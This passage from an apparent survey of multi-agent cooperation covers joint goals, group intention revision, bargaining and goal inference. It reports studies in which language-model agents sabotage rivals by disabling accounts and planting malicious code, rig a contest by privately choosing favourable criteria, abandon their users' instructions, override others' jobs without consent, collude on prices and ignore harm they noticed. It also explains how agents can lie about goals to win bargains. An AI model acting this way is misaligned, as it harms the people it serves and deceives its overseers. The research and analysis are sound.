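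All these experiments measure answers to questions, and accepting a wrong answer isn't the same as adopting a goal. But an agent's goals depend on its beliefs, and Castelfranchi describes changing another agent's beliefs as a way to change its goals. If several assistants tell Ana's assistant that she has cancelled the meeting, it may stop trying to arrange it, even though nobody asked it to stop.

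*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what agents do. In its simulated workflows, agents consistently overrode plans that met the required standards when an agent with apparent authority favoured something else. In group discussions, the majority could also prevail over a moderator who started with the opposite view.

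## How does a group commit to a shared goal and revise it?

Suppose Ana's and Ben's assistants both want to arrange a meeting today, and each knows that the other wants this too. At noon, Ben's assistant learns that Ben has missed his train and can't come. It gives up the goal as impossible and turns to other work without telling Ana's assistant, which keeps 13:00 free, looks for a room and waits for a reply. Neither has broken any rule about its own goal, but they haven't acted as a team.

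### Why the same goal doesn't make a team

*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic act at the same time and coordinate through signs and rules, but nobody would call this teamwork. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses an example with two drivers to show that matching intentions are not enough for teamwork either. Driver A will lead driver B until B knows the way home. Both intend this, and each knows that the other does. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the goal, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. Even considerate drivers can misunderstand each other, because each has to guess what the other is doing. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on.

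Language-model agents can fail as a team even when they have nothing to lose by helping each other. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) grouped ten copies of a model and told them all to maximise the group's revenue. Each task required four pieces of information, which other agents often held. An agent lost nothing by sharing its information, but earned nothing itself either. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as they could have with perfect cooperation, while groups of the weaker o3-mini completed 50%.

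To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3's performance reached 95%, so it could handle the rest of the task. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer, its performance was 15%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 was withholding information. But o3-mini answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary version, yet its performance fell to 17% with automatic requests, so the automatic requests may themselves have caused problems. The models date from 2025, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 79% in the ordinary version.

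### The duty to tell the others

Levesque and colleagues propose that a team needs a joint persistent goal. An individual persistent goal lasts until the agent believes that it has been achieved or never can be. Simply replacing belief with mutual belief doesn't make this definition work for a team, because one member may learn something alone. Mutual belief means that each member believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on. Once Ben's assistant knows that Ben can't come, it must drop the meeting, so the two assistants no longer share the goal. Yet the definition requires them to share it until they mutually believe that the meeting is off. Letting the commitment lapse whenever mutual belief fails wouldn't work either, because any doubt about the other member would then end it.

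Their solution is to require something weaker of each member. An agent has *p* as a weak goal if one of these is true:

- It doesn't believe that *p* is true yet, and wants *p* to come true.
- It believes that *p* is true, and wants this to become mutually believed.
- It believes that *p* is impossible, and wants that to become mutually believed.

Two agents have a joint persistent goal *p*, for a reason *q*, if they mutually believe that *p* is not yet true and that both want it, and if

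WEAK(*p*) until MB(*p*) or MB(*p* is impossible) or MB(not *q*)

MB stands for mutual belief, and WEAK(*p*) for the mutual belief that each has *p* at least as a weak goal. Under this definition, Ben's assistant may stop arranging the meeting, but it must then adopt the goal of telling Ana's assistant and keep that goal until both believe that the meeting is off. The same applies if either assistant privately learns that they have succeeded.

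Ana's assistant keeps working towards the meeting even if it suspects that Ben's has given up. Levesque and colleagues argue that this is rational because the assistant can rely on its partner to tell it if the work is futile, and because a team whose members quit at the first doubt would break up. However, a member's commitment to its own part depends on what the others do, just as someone moving a piano shouldn't start lifting one end if the person at the other end can't lift.

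The definition assumes that the members can always reach mutual belief. On an unreliable network, Ben's assistant can't be certain that its message arrived, and Ana's can't be certain that its acknowledgement did. The agents could use the reason *q* to handle this, by agreeing in advance that the commitment expires at a certain hour. The definition also requires trust from the start. If Ana's assistant suspects that Ben's doesn't really want a meeting, they have no joint commitment, even if the suspicion is wrong.

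### Sharing an unfinished plan

A joint persistent goal doesn't specify how the group will achieve it or who will do what. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, cover this in their theory of SharedPlans. In their main example, Kate and Dan make dinner together. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes lasagne, and they make the dessert together. Their plan has three components:

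- They mutually believe in a recipe for the dinner as a whole, which may be incomplete.
- Each intends that they make the dinner, and that the other succeeds with his or her part.
- Each has a plan for his or her own dish, and they have a shared plan for the dessert.

Any of these can be unfinished. Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs but not yet found a recipe, in which case she has to be committed to finding one. She doesn't need to know how Dan will make the lasagne, as long as she believes he can.

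The second component relies on a distinction between intending to do something and intending that something be the case. Kate intends to make the appetiser, so she has to work out how. She can't intend to make Dan's lasagne, since that is his job, but she can intend that he be able to make it. This second intention stops her from planning to use their only pan when he needs it, and gives her a reason to help if he has trouble. In Levesque and colleagues' theory, members also care about each other's actions, but Grosz and Kraus describe this support in more detail and apply it to every level of a complicated plan.

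The theories differ on when an agent must communicate. Under SharedPlans, if Kate can't make the appetiser but still intends that they have dinner, she will consider telling Dan, because he may be able to help. But if she drops out of the dinner, she has to tell him only if some other intention requires it, such as wanting to cook with him again. Grosz and Kraus see this flexibility as an advantage, since some people leave without explanation and a designer may want agents that can do the same. The fixed duty to communicate seems safer for assistants that represent different people. Ben's assistant may never deal with Ana's again, and under SharedPlans it could then drop out without notice and leave Ana waiting.

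Grosz and Kraus build a SharedPlan entirely from individual intentions and beliefs, including beliefs about each other, so the plan requires no separate group mind. The group must have agreed procedures for choosing recipes and assigning tasks, but Grosz and Kraus let the designer choose those procedures.

### Do a group's intentions fit together?

An agent may belong to several groups at once, so a change in one group's plans can upset another's. Motamed, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Revision of Group Intentions*, give every coalition, meaning any non-empty set of agents, its own intention. Two agents form three coalitions, since each counts as a coalition alone and they form another together. (A coalition with nothing to do has an intention that is trivially true.)

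The researchers define two tests of whether such a set of intentions is coherent. The set is weakly coherent if the agents could all act, within the known constraints, in a way that fulfils every coalition's intention. It is strongly coherent if each coalition's own actions are also enough to fulfil its intention, whatever the other agents do.

In the example, Alice and Bob are finishing an article. Somebody has to write a proof and somebody has to write the introduction before they can discuss the article. The article is done once they have both taken part in the discussion. The table shows three sets of intentions they might have. In each, the pair also intends to have the article done after two steps.

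| Alice intends to | Bob intends to | Weakly coherent | Strongly coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| write the proof | write the introduction | yes | yes |
| write the proof | write the introduction, then discuss | yes | no |
| write the introduction | write the introduction | no | no |

In the first row, each can do their own part alone, and together they can finish the article. In the second, Bob alone intends to discuss the article in the next step, but he can't do so unless Alice writes the proof, and she might rest instead. In the third, nobody writes the proof, so they can't finish on time.

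The strong test is so strict that Bob fails it in the second row even though Alice intends to do exactly what he needs. The weak test lets each coalition count on everyone else's help. Motamed and colleagues mention a compromise that requires a coalition to succeed only if the others act on their own intentions. The second row would presumably pass this third test, but they leave the test to future work because their main proof doesn't cover it.

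The strong test also shows who should hold an intention. An intention to meet at 13:00 fails the test if only Ana's assistant holds it, because Ben's assistant might refuse, but it passes if the two assistants hold it as a pair.

### Revising intentions with as little change as possible

Motamed and colleagues then ask how a group should revise its intentions when new ones arrive. They require four main things of a revision:

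- The group accepts the new intentions.
- If the old and new intentions are coherent together, the group keeps them all.
- If the new intentions are coherent, so is the result.
- Equivalent intentions lead to equivalent results, however somebody words them.

Some more technical conditions ensure that the group changes no more than it has to.

In the second example, agents *a* and *b* each intend to do *x*, and the pair then receives a new directive that exactly one of them must do it. For instance, *x* could be booking a room for the meeting, with Ana's assistant as *a* and Ben's as *b*.

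| Who books a room | Follows the directive | Keeps the intention of Ana's assistant | Keeps the intention of Ben's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | no | yes | yes |
| Only Ana's assistant | yes | yes | no |
| Only Ben's assistant | yes | no | yes |
| Neither | no | no | no |

Two outcomes satisfy the directive, and each requires dropping one old intention. Nothing in the example makes either one better, so Motamed and colleagues have the revision return both. They think a principled method should not pick one arbitrarily.

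Their main result, a representation theorem, is that a method of revision meets the conditions above exactly when a suitable ordering of the ways the agents could act describes it. The ordering ranks each way of acting by how close it comes to fulfilling the old intentions. The revision considers only those that fulfil the new intentions and keeps the ones that no other outranks. Similar theorems for single agents assumed that any two options could be compared. Motamed and colleagues drop this assumption, which is why a revision can end in a tie. The theorem holds for both kinds of coherence, up to a fixed time horizon.

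The theorem doesn't determine which ordering to use. Motamed and colleagues work out one in which a group keeps its old intentions for as long as possible and abandons only the later parts of its plan. This ordering doesn't settle the room example, since both repairs break an intention at the same moment. A designer can also add priorities, such as preserving the intentions of as many coalitions as possible, but the repairs would still tie because each preserves the same number. A rule that favours Ana's assistant would break the tie, but somebody would have to justify it to Ben.

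The agents therefore still have to choose the same repair from among equally good ones. If each assistant picks one at random independently, half the time they will pick different ones, and then either both will book a room or neither will. They could bargain, follow a convention or ask their principals. The theory also doesn't cover how the members learn of the new directive, or what to do if they are unsure whether an action will succeed. Motamed and colleagues leave uncertain environments and more practical revision methods to future work.

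### Shared goals in teams of language-model agents

Designers of classical agents could use formal message languages that defined what counts as a request or a promise. Language-model agents mostly use ordinary language, and Dignum and Dignum warn that this can lead to inconsistent commitments. Two such agents may work together for hours without settling who is responsible for the result.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team looks after a shared goal as well as a single agent does. The basic team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each coder. The coders shared their files but couldn't message one another. The researchers ran each of five Claude models about 30 times in each arrangement.

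In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Meeting the safety goal meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient, so no program could achieve both goals.

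The team's programs usually caught fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to weigh views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a small gap on one task doesn't reliably predict a small gap on another. Programs with lower safety scores generally saved money or attracted more views, so a lower score isn't simply a failure. Srinivasan and colleagues take the single agent's choice as the standard.

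They attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group leave a problem to one another. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. The teams did all three less often. Some agents noticed the harm but said that somebody else should fix it, argued that it didn't need fixing, or ignored it. An agent that notices the harm and says nothing violates the duty to tell the others. But that duty begins only when an agent learns of a problem, and often nobody in the team had run the program on real data.

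These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task but only 16% on the recommender task, where something else must explain most of the gap. Even the sepsis result doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the advantage, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them.

The researchers also tried changing the team. In one version, they named a coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to edit any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification for all the coders before dividing up the work. The table shows the estimated gain in safety score over the basic team across the five models, in percentage points.

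| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Combining the lead and the specification worked best, but it still fell short of the single agent on the recommender task. The lead alone made a large difference on the sepsis task but no significant difference on the recommender task. The two measures seem to work differently. With a lead, the team tested its program more and fixed more of the harm it found. The specification barely changed how often agents tested, and Srinivasan and colleagues think it made each coder's decisions more cautious.

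Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system. Giving one member the goal and the authority to act on it helped more in these experiments, which suggests that a team needs more than a goal that all its members hold.

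The evidence is limited to Claude models and to tasks the researchers chose because an earlier study had found a gap there. That study, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), had simulated consulting firms write business proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on, so the objection didn't lead the group to reconsider its goal. Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the consulting tasks and found a clear gap for Opus 4.1 but smaller ones for most of the other models. Adding an ethics lead with authority over the team closed the gap for Opus 4.1.

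Some shared limits may not need an owner within the team. *Global Coherence* (2026) describes a team of three agents with a joint allowance of 20 command runs. Each run was reasonable on its own, but the team used about three times its allowance, and showing it the running total didn't help. The violations stopped when the surrounding software refused the 21st run. This works for a limit that software can check by counting, but not for a goal like patient safety, which requires judgment.

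### Who may cancel a commitment?

A group also needs to know who can end a commitment. Under the definition of a joint persistent goal, both members have to agree that their reason for the goal no longer holds. A promise is different, because the person who received it can release the agent without anyone else's agreement. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents respect this in a simulated office chat. An assistant promised one colleague to do something later, such as book a room once the agenda was final, and then somebody cancelled the request.

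Larger models often accepted a cancellation from the wrong person. When a colleague with no authority over the request told them not to bother, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. Some smaller models kept a promise even after the right person cancelled it. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 69% of runs where the person who had received the promise cancelled the request directly. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, but booked the room a few turns later when the agenda was ready.

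The two errors needed different remedies. A written policy on who may cancel a request made the larger models check with the right person, but it didn't stop the smaller ones from acting on cancelled promises. That error disappeared in four of five models when the agent kept a ledger of its promises and whether each still stood. gpt-6-luna handled 49% of cases correctly with the policy alone and 83% with both the policy and the ledger. The experiment tested promises by a single assistant, so it doesn't show whether several agents could keep such a ledger consistent among themselves.

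## How can agents with different goals agree on one?

Ana's and Ben's assistants both want a meeting today, but Ana prefers an early slot and Ben prefers a late one. The assistants have to agree on a slot before they can commit to it as a pair. Economists call this a bargaining problem because both sides gain from an agreement but prefer different ones.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing a meeting time. Ana assigns a value of 10 to 11:00, 6 to 13:00 and 2 to 15:00, while Ben assigns 1, 5 and 8 to the same slots. If they don't agree, there is no meeting and each gets 0. The pair (0, 0) is the disagreement point.

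In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. If *u* is what a party gets from the outcome and *d* is what it gets from disagreement, the rule maximises

(*u*<sub>Ana</sub> − *d*<sub>Ana</sub>) × (*u*<sub>Ben</sub> − *d*<sub>Ben</sub>)

| Slot | Ana | Ben | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
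| 13:00 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 30 |
| 15:00 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 16 |

The product selects 13:00, while the sum leaves a tie between 11:00 and 13:00. The sum also depends on the scale of each assistant's scores. If Ben's assistant scored everything ten times higher, the sums would be 20, 56 and 82, and 15:00 would win. The products would be 100, 300 and 160, so 13:00 would still win. With the product, nobody has to decide how many of Ana's points equal one of Ben's.

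Nash derived the product from conditions that he thought a fair outcome should meet. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, list them as follows:

- Neither party does worse than it would without an agreement.
- No other outcome is better for one party and no worse for the other.
- If the parties are in symmetric positions, they gain equally.
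- Changing the units or the zero point of one party's scale makes no difference.
- Removing options that the rule didn't select makes no difference.

Nash proved that only the product rule meets all five conditions. The last is the easiest to dispute. If Ben turns out to be busy at 11:00, the rule still selects 13:00, even though Ana has lost her favourite slot and Ben might now argue for a later one. Zlotkin and Rosenschein don't assume this condition in their work.

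Nash's proof also requires a continuous range of possible deals, but the assistants have only three fixed slots. They can fill the gaps with lotteries, such as a coin toss between 13:00 and 15:00, though with these numbers no lottery beats 13:00.

### How an alternative changes the deal

Now suppose that if the talks fail, Ben can discuss the matter with one of Ana's colleagues, which would be worth 4 to him. Ana would still get 0. Ben's gains from the three slots are now −3, 1 and 4, so he would reject 11:00. The product of their gains is 6 × 1 = 6 at 13:00 and 2 × 4 = 8 at 15:00, which makes 15:00 the best fixed slot.

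A lottery does better still. If 13:00 has a chance of *p* and 15:00 has the remaining chance, Ana expects 2 + 4*p* and Ben expects to gain 4 − 3*p*. The product is

(2 + 4*p*)(4 − 3*p*) = 8 + 10*p* − 12*p*²

which is largest when *p* = 5/12. The assistants would therefore give 13:00 a chance of 5/12 and 15:00 a chance of 7/12. Ana expects about 3.7 from this lottery, down from 6, and Ben expects 6.75, up from 5. Ben never uses his alternative, and neither person has changed their mind about the slots. An assistant can thus change the agreed goal just by finding its principal something better to fall back on.

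However, an alternative doesn't always belong in the formula. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) criticise economists for routinely treating outside options as the disagreement point. They predict that an option affects the deal only if a bargainer would actually leave to take it, and this prediction did well in their experiment. Ben already gets 5 at 13:00, so he has no reason to leave for an alternative worth 4. On this view, his threat to leave has no effect and the meeting stays at 13:00. If the alternative were worth 6, his threat would be credible, and Ana's assistant would have to offer him at least 6, for instance through a lottery that gives 13:00 a two-thirds chance.

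The right calculation depends on how the talks might end. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) analyzes bargainers who take turns making offers. In one model they want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other because the talks might break down at any moment. As these pressures become very small, both models lead to Nash's solution, provided the disagreement point is chosen to suit the model. The 4 belongs in the formula if Ben's assistant will automatically book the colleague when the connection fails, but not if Ben can get the 4 only by choosing to walk away.

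### When both goals can't be met

Ana and Ben both want to meet, but Zlotkin and Rosenschein also cover agents whose goals can't all be achieved. They represent a goal as a set of acceptable states of the world and give it a worth, which is the most work the agent would do to achieve it. An agent's utility from a deal is the worth of its goal, if the deal achieves it, minus the agent's share of the work.

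They distinguish several kinds of encounter. In a cooperative encounter, each agent does better with the other around than it would alone. In a compromise, a deal can achieve both goals, but each agent would have preferred to be alone. In a conflict, no deal that achieves both goals is worthwhile for both agents, perhaps because no state of the world satisfies both goals.

In one example, two robots that move blocks compromise on a joint plan with an easy role that costs 2 and a hard role that costs 6. One robot's goal is worth 3 and the other's is worth 6, so they have 9 − 8 = 1 unit of utility to share. The product rule splits it equally by giving the robot with the less valuable goal the easy role with a probability of 7/8. The robot that cares more about its goal therefore usually does more of the work.

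In a conflict, the agents can toss a coin to decide whose goal to pursue. If the first agent wins with probability *p*, the product of their expected utilities is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. Under the product rule, the coin should therefore be fair however much each agent has at stake. That may be fair to the agents, but it is inefficient when one has much more to gain. If agents could pay each other, the one with more to gain could pay the other to let it pursue its goal, but Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that the agents have no money.

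The agents can often do better than a plain coin toss. Suppose two agents each want to swap the blocks in a different stack and leave the other stack alone. Each goal is worth 10 units of effort to the agent that wants it. Achieving it takes 8 units if that agent works alone, or 2 units from each agent if both help. If the winner of the toss works alone, each agent's expected gain is ½ × (10 − 8) = 1. If both commit to helping whoever wins, each agent's expected gain is ½ × (10 − 2) − ½ × 2 = 3, which is more than the 2 it would gain if the other agent weren't there.

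After the coin lands, the loser works towards a goal it doesn't share and gains nothing by doing so. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that designers build agents to keep their public commitments, and that somebody enforces these if necessary. This is a strong assumption for language-model agents, because those in the negotiation experiment described earlier broke contracts when it was convenient.

Agents may prefer to gamble even when they could achieve both goals. In another example, each goal is worth 26 and achieving both costs each agent 24 on average, for a utility of 2. The agents could instead do only the part that both goals require, at a cost of 4 each, and then toss a coin. The winner achieves its goal at a further cost of 10, and the loser gets nothing. Each agent's expected utility is ½ × (26 − 10) − 4 = 4, twice as much as before, although one goal is certain to fail. The theory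 assumes agents that prefer a 51% chance of $100 to a sure $50, and Ana might not want her assistant to take such a bet for her.

### Misstating a goal

All these calculations require each side to know what the other wants. In the original example, with both disagreement values at 0, Ben's assistant could claim that 13:00 is worth only 2 to him. The products would become 10, 12 and 16, so the rule would select 15:00. Ben would get 8 instead of 5, and Ana would get 2 instead of 6.

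An agent can also lie about the goal itself. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's cases, two agents want different arrangements of blocks, and each could achieve its own alone with 8 units of work. Together they can achieve both, with one agent doing 2 units and the other doing 6. If both are honest, they toss a coin for the roles and each expects a utility of 4. But if one agent pretends to have a goal it could achieve alone with 2 units, it can refuse to do more than that, so the other agent has to take the harder role. The liar's real utility is then 6 and the other agent's is 2. The liar still gets the arrangement it wants, because the only state that satisfies both the pretended goal and the other agent's goal also satisfies the liar's real one.

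Zlotkin and Rosenschein could not find a mechanism under which agents do best by telling the truth when their goals are private. When goals are public but their worth is private, they compare a strict negotiation rule with a tolerant one. The rules differ when each agent declares that its goal is worth less than the effort of achieving it alone. The strict rule ends the negotiation, which discourages agents from declaring too little but also prevents some useful deals between agents that really value their goals that little. The tolerant rule lets them continue, which allows those deals but can reward an agent for understating its goal's worth. Under both rules, an agent generally does best by declaring just enough worth to secure a deal, whatever its goal is really worth.

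### Asking why

Bargaining over slots takes Ana's preferences as fixed. *Towards Interest-Based Negotiation* (Rahwan, Sonenberg and Dignum, 2003) points out that people often prefer something because it serves another goal, so discussing that goal can change the preference. In the paper's example, two children fight over a banana. One wants to eat it, and the other wants the peel so that the teacher will slip on it. Once they exchange reasons, one can take the fruit and the other the peel.

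In this theory, a goal depends on the broader goals it serves, the beliefs that justify it, the subgoals needed to achieve it and the role the agent plays. Another agent can try to change the goal by challenging any of these supports. Suppose Ana wants to meet at 11:00 because she needs a figure from Ben for a call at noon. Ben's assistant could respond in several ways:

- The meeting isn't necessary for the call, because Ben can email the figure now.
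- The call is at 16:00, so Ana is mistaken about the deadline.
- No room is free at 11:00.
- The client has cancelled the call, so Ana no longer needs the figure.

Each reply gives Ana's assistant a reason to reconsider 11:00. But Rahwan and colleagues stress that arguing about goals differs from arguing about facts. A buyer who believes a red car is green is wrong, but one who wants a green car can keep wanting one whatever the seller says. If Ana simply likes to meet early, Ben's assistant can't prove her wrong, though it can offer her something else.

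Suppose Ben emails the figure and Ana now values all three slots at 6. The products become 6, 30 and 48, so the best slot is 15:00. Ana gets as much as she would have from the earlier bargain at 13:00, and Ben gets 8 instead of 5. Exchanging reasons made Ben better off without making Ana worse off, which bargaining over her original values could not have done.

Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues (2010), in *An empirical study of interest-based negotiation*, tested the idea by simulation. In their introductory example, a customer wants to rent a car but can't afford the dealer's lowest price of $300. The dealer asks what the car is for, learns that the customer has to get to a conference in Sydney, and sells him a plane ticket for $250. In the simulations, two agents exchanged resources they needed for their plans, and each overestimated or underestimated the value of the other's resources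 by up to 70%. Some pairs could only bargain, while others could also ask about each other's goals after a failed bargain and suggest cheaper ways to achieve them.

When both agents could ask, the pair achieved about 8 more goals per 100 negotiations than pairs that only bargained. Asking made no difference when both agents overestimated the value of the other's resources, because they were willing to give too much and agreed at once. Asking helped when at least one agent underestimated that value. In a few cases asking made the outcome worse, because a suggestion changed the order in which the agents tried their plans and they ran out of plans that would have worked. When only one agent could make suggestions, the other benefited more from them.

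Explaining a goal also gives the other side something to exploit. If Ben's assistant learns that Ana needs the figure before noon, it can delay until she will accept almost anything. It could also invent a goal for Ben, then offer to drop it in return for a concession. Pasquier and colleagues could not show that honest agents are safe from such tricks. They found no case in which an agent could clearly calculate that it would gain by cheating. This is limited reassurance, because their model is too complex for its agents to work out a good manipulation, and a language-model agent might try one anyway.

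### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had directly conflicting goals. Three copies of the same Claude model were each told to rewrite the same Python server program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. They had four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes with each of several models.

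All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and planted malicious code that seemed to come from another agent. Anthropic sorted the endings into three kinds:

- Force: an agent locks the others out, for example by removing their administrator rights.
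- Passivity: all but one of the agents give up.
- Truce: all the agents agree on a resolution, such as standing down.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5, a more capable model, ended in a truce. That figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some runs an agent first won by force and then reversed the lockout before the agents made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can use force more quickly.

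Many of the truces began when the agents realised the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They apologised in shared files, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in. Because all three agents in a run were copies of one model, they may have understood one another more easily than agents from different companies would.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which language performed best. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed the program over to the Rust agent, and abandoned their users' instructions. Like the coin toss in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's theory, the contest turned a conflict into a decision that all the agents accepted. But unlike a fair coin, a contest can favour one side through the choice of test. The Rust agent had reasoned privately that Rust would probably win on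 performance, and looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others. It also reminded itself not to look as if it were "metric shopping".

### Who may give up a user's goal?

The losing agents probably did not have the authority to concede. Their users had asked for Go and TypeScript, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the users had agreed to a contest or chosen speed as the criterion. A user might want Go because her team already knows it, and a performance test would not measure that. The agents therefore decided both whether to give up their instructions and what counted as a good reason to do so.

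Instead of choosing a winner, each agent could have suspended its goal, restored the program to a working state and reported the conflict. The best defence of the agents is that three incompatible instructions can't all succeed, and that any settlement was better for the users than hours of sabotage, but a pause would also have ended the sabotage. An agent generally needs much less authority to pause its work than to abandon it, because its principal can reverse a pause. Asking the principal is harder when they are unavailable and a delay would be harmful, but a choice of programming language can usually wait.

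An agent that never concedes anything would negotiate poorly, so its principal has to let it make some concessions. Ana could let her assistant choose any of the three slots, but require it to ask before giving up the meeting or agreeing to a lottery. A deal she permits could still be unfair to outsiders, because agents can agree at other people's expense, as Anthropic's agents did when they colluded on prices in a simulated market.

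Training may make it harder to find the right balance. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that agents that readily abandon their own task for a group's are more likely to collude on a large scale. He also thinks that training agents to resist exploitation could tie them too closely to their current goals, making them harder to correct or leading them to take extreme action. The contest has elements of both problems, since agents that first sabotaged each other later set aside their instructions in order to keep a bargain.

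### One agent each or one for everyone

If bargaining between assistants causes so much trouble, Ana and Ben might do better to share one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared shared and separate assistants in 77 scenarios, normally with 20 runs of each arrangement per scenario. In the shared arrangement, one coordinator served every user. In the separate arrangement, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. A third version kept the separate agents but did not let them message one another directly. The users wanted different things from a shared resource, but their requests left room for useful compromises.

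The study used four simulated settings. In the first three, researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs overnight, programmers competed to get their fixes into a software release, and patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. In the fourth, groups of people ordered food together or made joint bookings. Not every model took part in every setting, but both Claude models did. The table gives their scores for the first three settings, as percentages of the best possible result.

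| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, one user in each group made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did. Without a direct channel for messages, separate agents reached only 7% (Opus 5) and 2% (Sonnet 5) of the best result on the shared budget. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 did better without the channel (81.0%, against 69.5% with it, in the runs available for comparison).

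The causes varied by setting. On the shared budget, many agents never acted, especially in large groups. When the number of users rose from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. The researchers then added a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, and told it to rank the jobs by value. With 4 or 8 users, these teams did better than the coordinator. In the software setting, teams reached 97% when everyone knew the release manager's priorities and the lead told them which fix to leave out. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the priorities.

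In the clinic, the agents tended to offer urgent patients a later date or another alternative when they should have moved a routine appointment. Stricter instructions, including one to act on information from relatives, raised success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both figures are higher than the coordinator's, but the coordinator was run without these instructions. The improvement suggests that much of the original gap came from unclear priorities and poor follow-through rather than difficulty in bargaining.

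For food orders and bookings, the main problem seems to have been timing. In 94–99% of completed team runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it before ordering only 47–67% of the time. When failed Opus 5 cases were rerun with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they were rerun without the check. Giving one agent sole control of the checkout barely helped.

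Some agents avoided bargaining by overriding one another. On the shared budget, the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also judged whether there was consent, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against human ones. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

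The score on the shared budget is the total value of the finished jobs, so it can rise even when an agent sacrifices somebody's job without asking. A coordinator or lead can also raise it by putting one user's work ahead of another's. A high score therefore doesn't show that every user would have accepted the result. A single agent serving several people still has to resolve conflicts between them, so Ana and Ben would have to decide how much each person's wishes count before sharing an assistant.

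## How can an agent infer another's goal?

Ana might book her own meetings for weeks without explaining her choices, and Ben's assistant may not reveal Ben's priorities. In both cases, Ana's assistant can watch what the other party does and estimate the goal behind it. Most methods for this assume that people and agents tend to choose actions that serve their goals, and work backwards from the actions to the likely goal.

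### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe goal inference as planning in reverse. A planner starts with a goal and looks for actions that would achieve it. An observer starts with the actions and asks how likely they would be under each possible goal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, turns the answers into probabilities:

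P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every candidate goal and scales the results so they add up to 1. P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer assigned to the goal beforehand.

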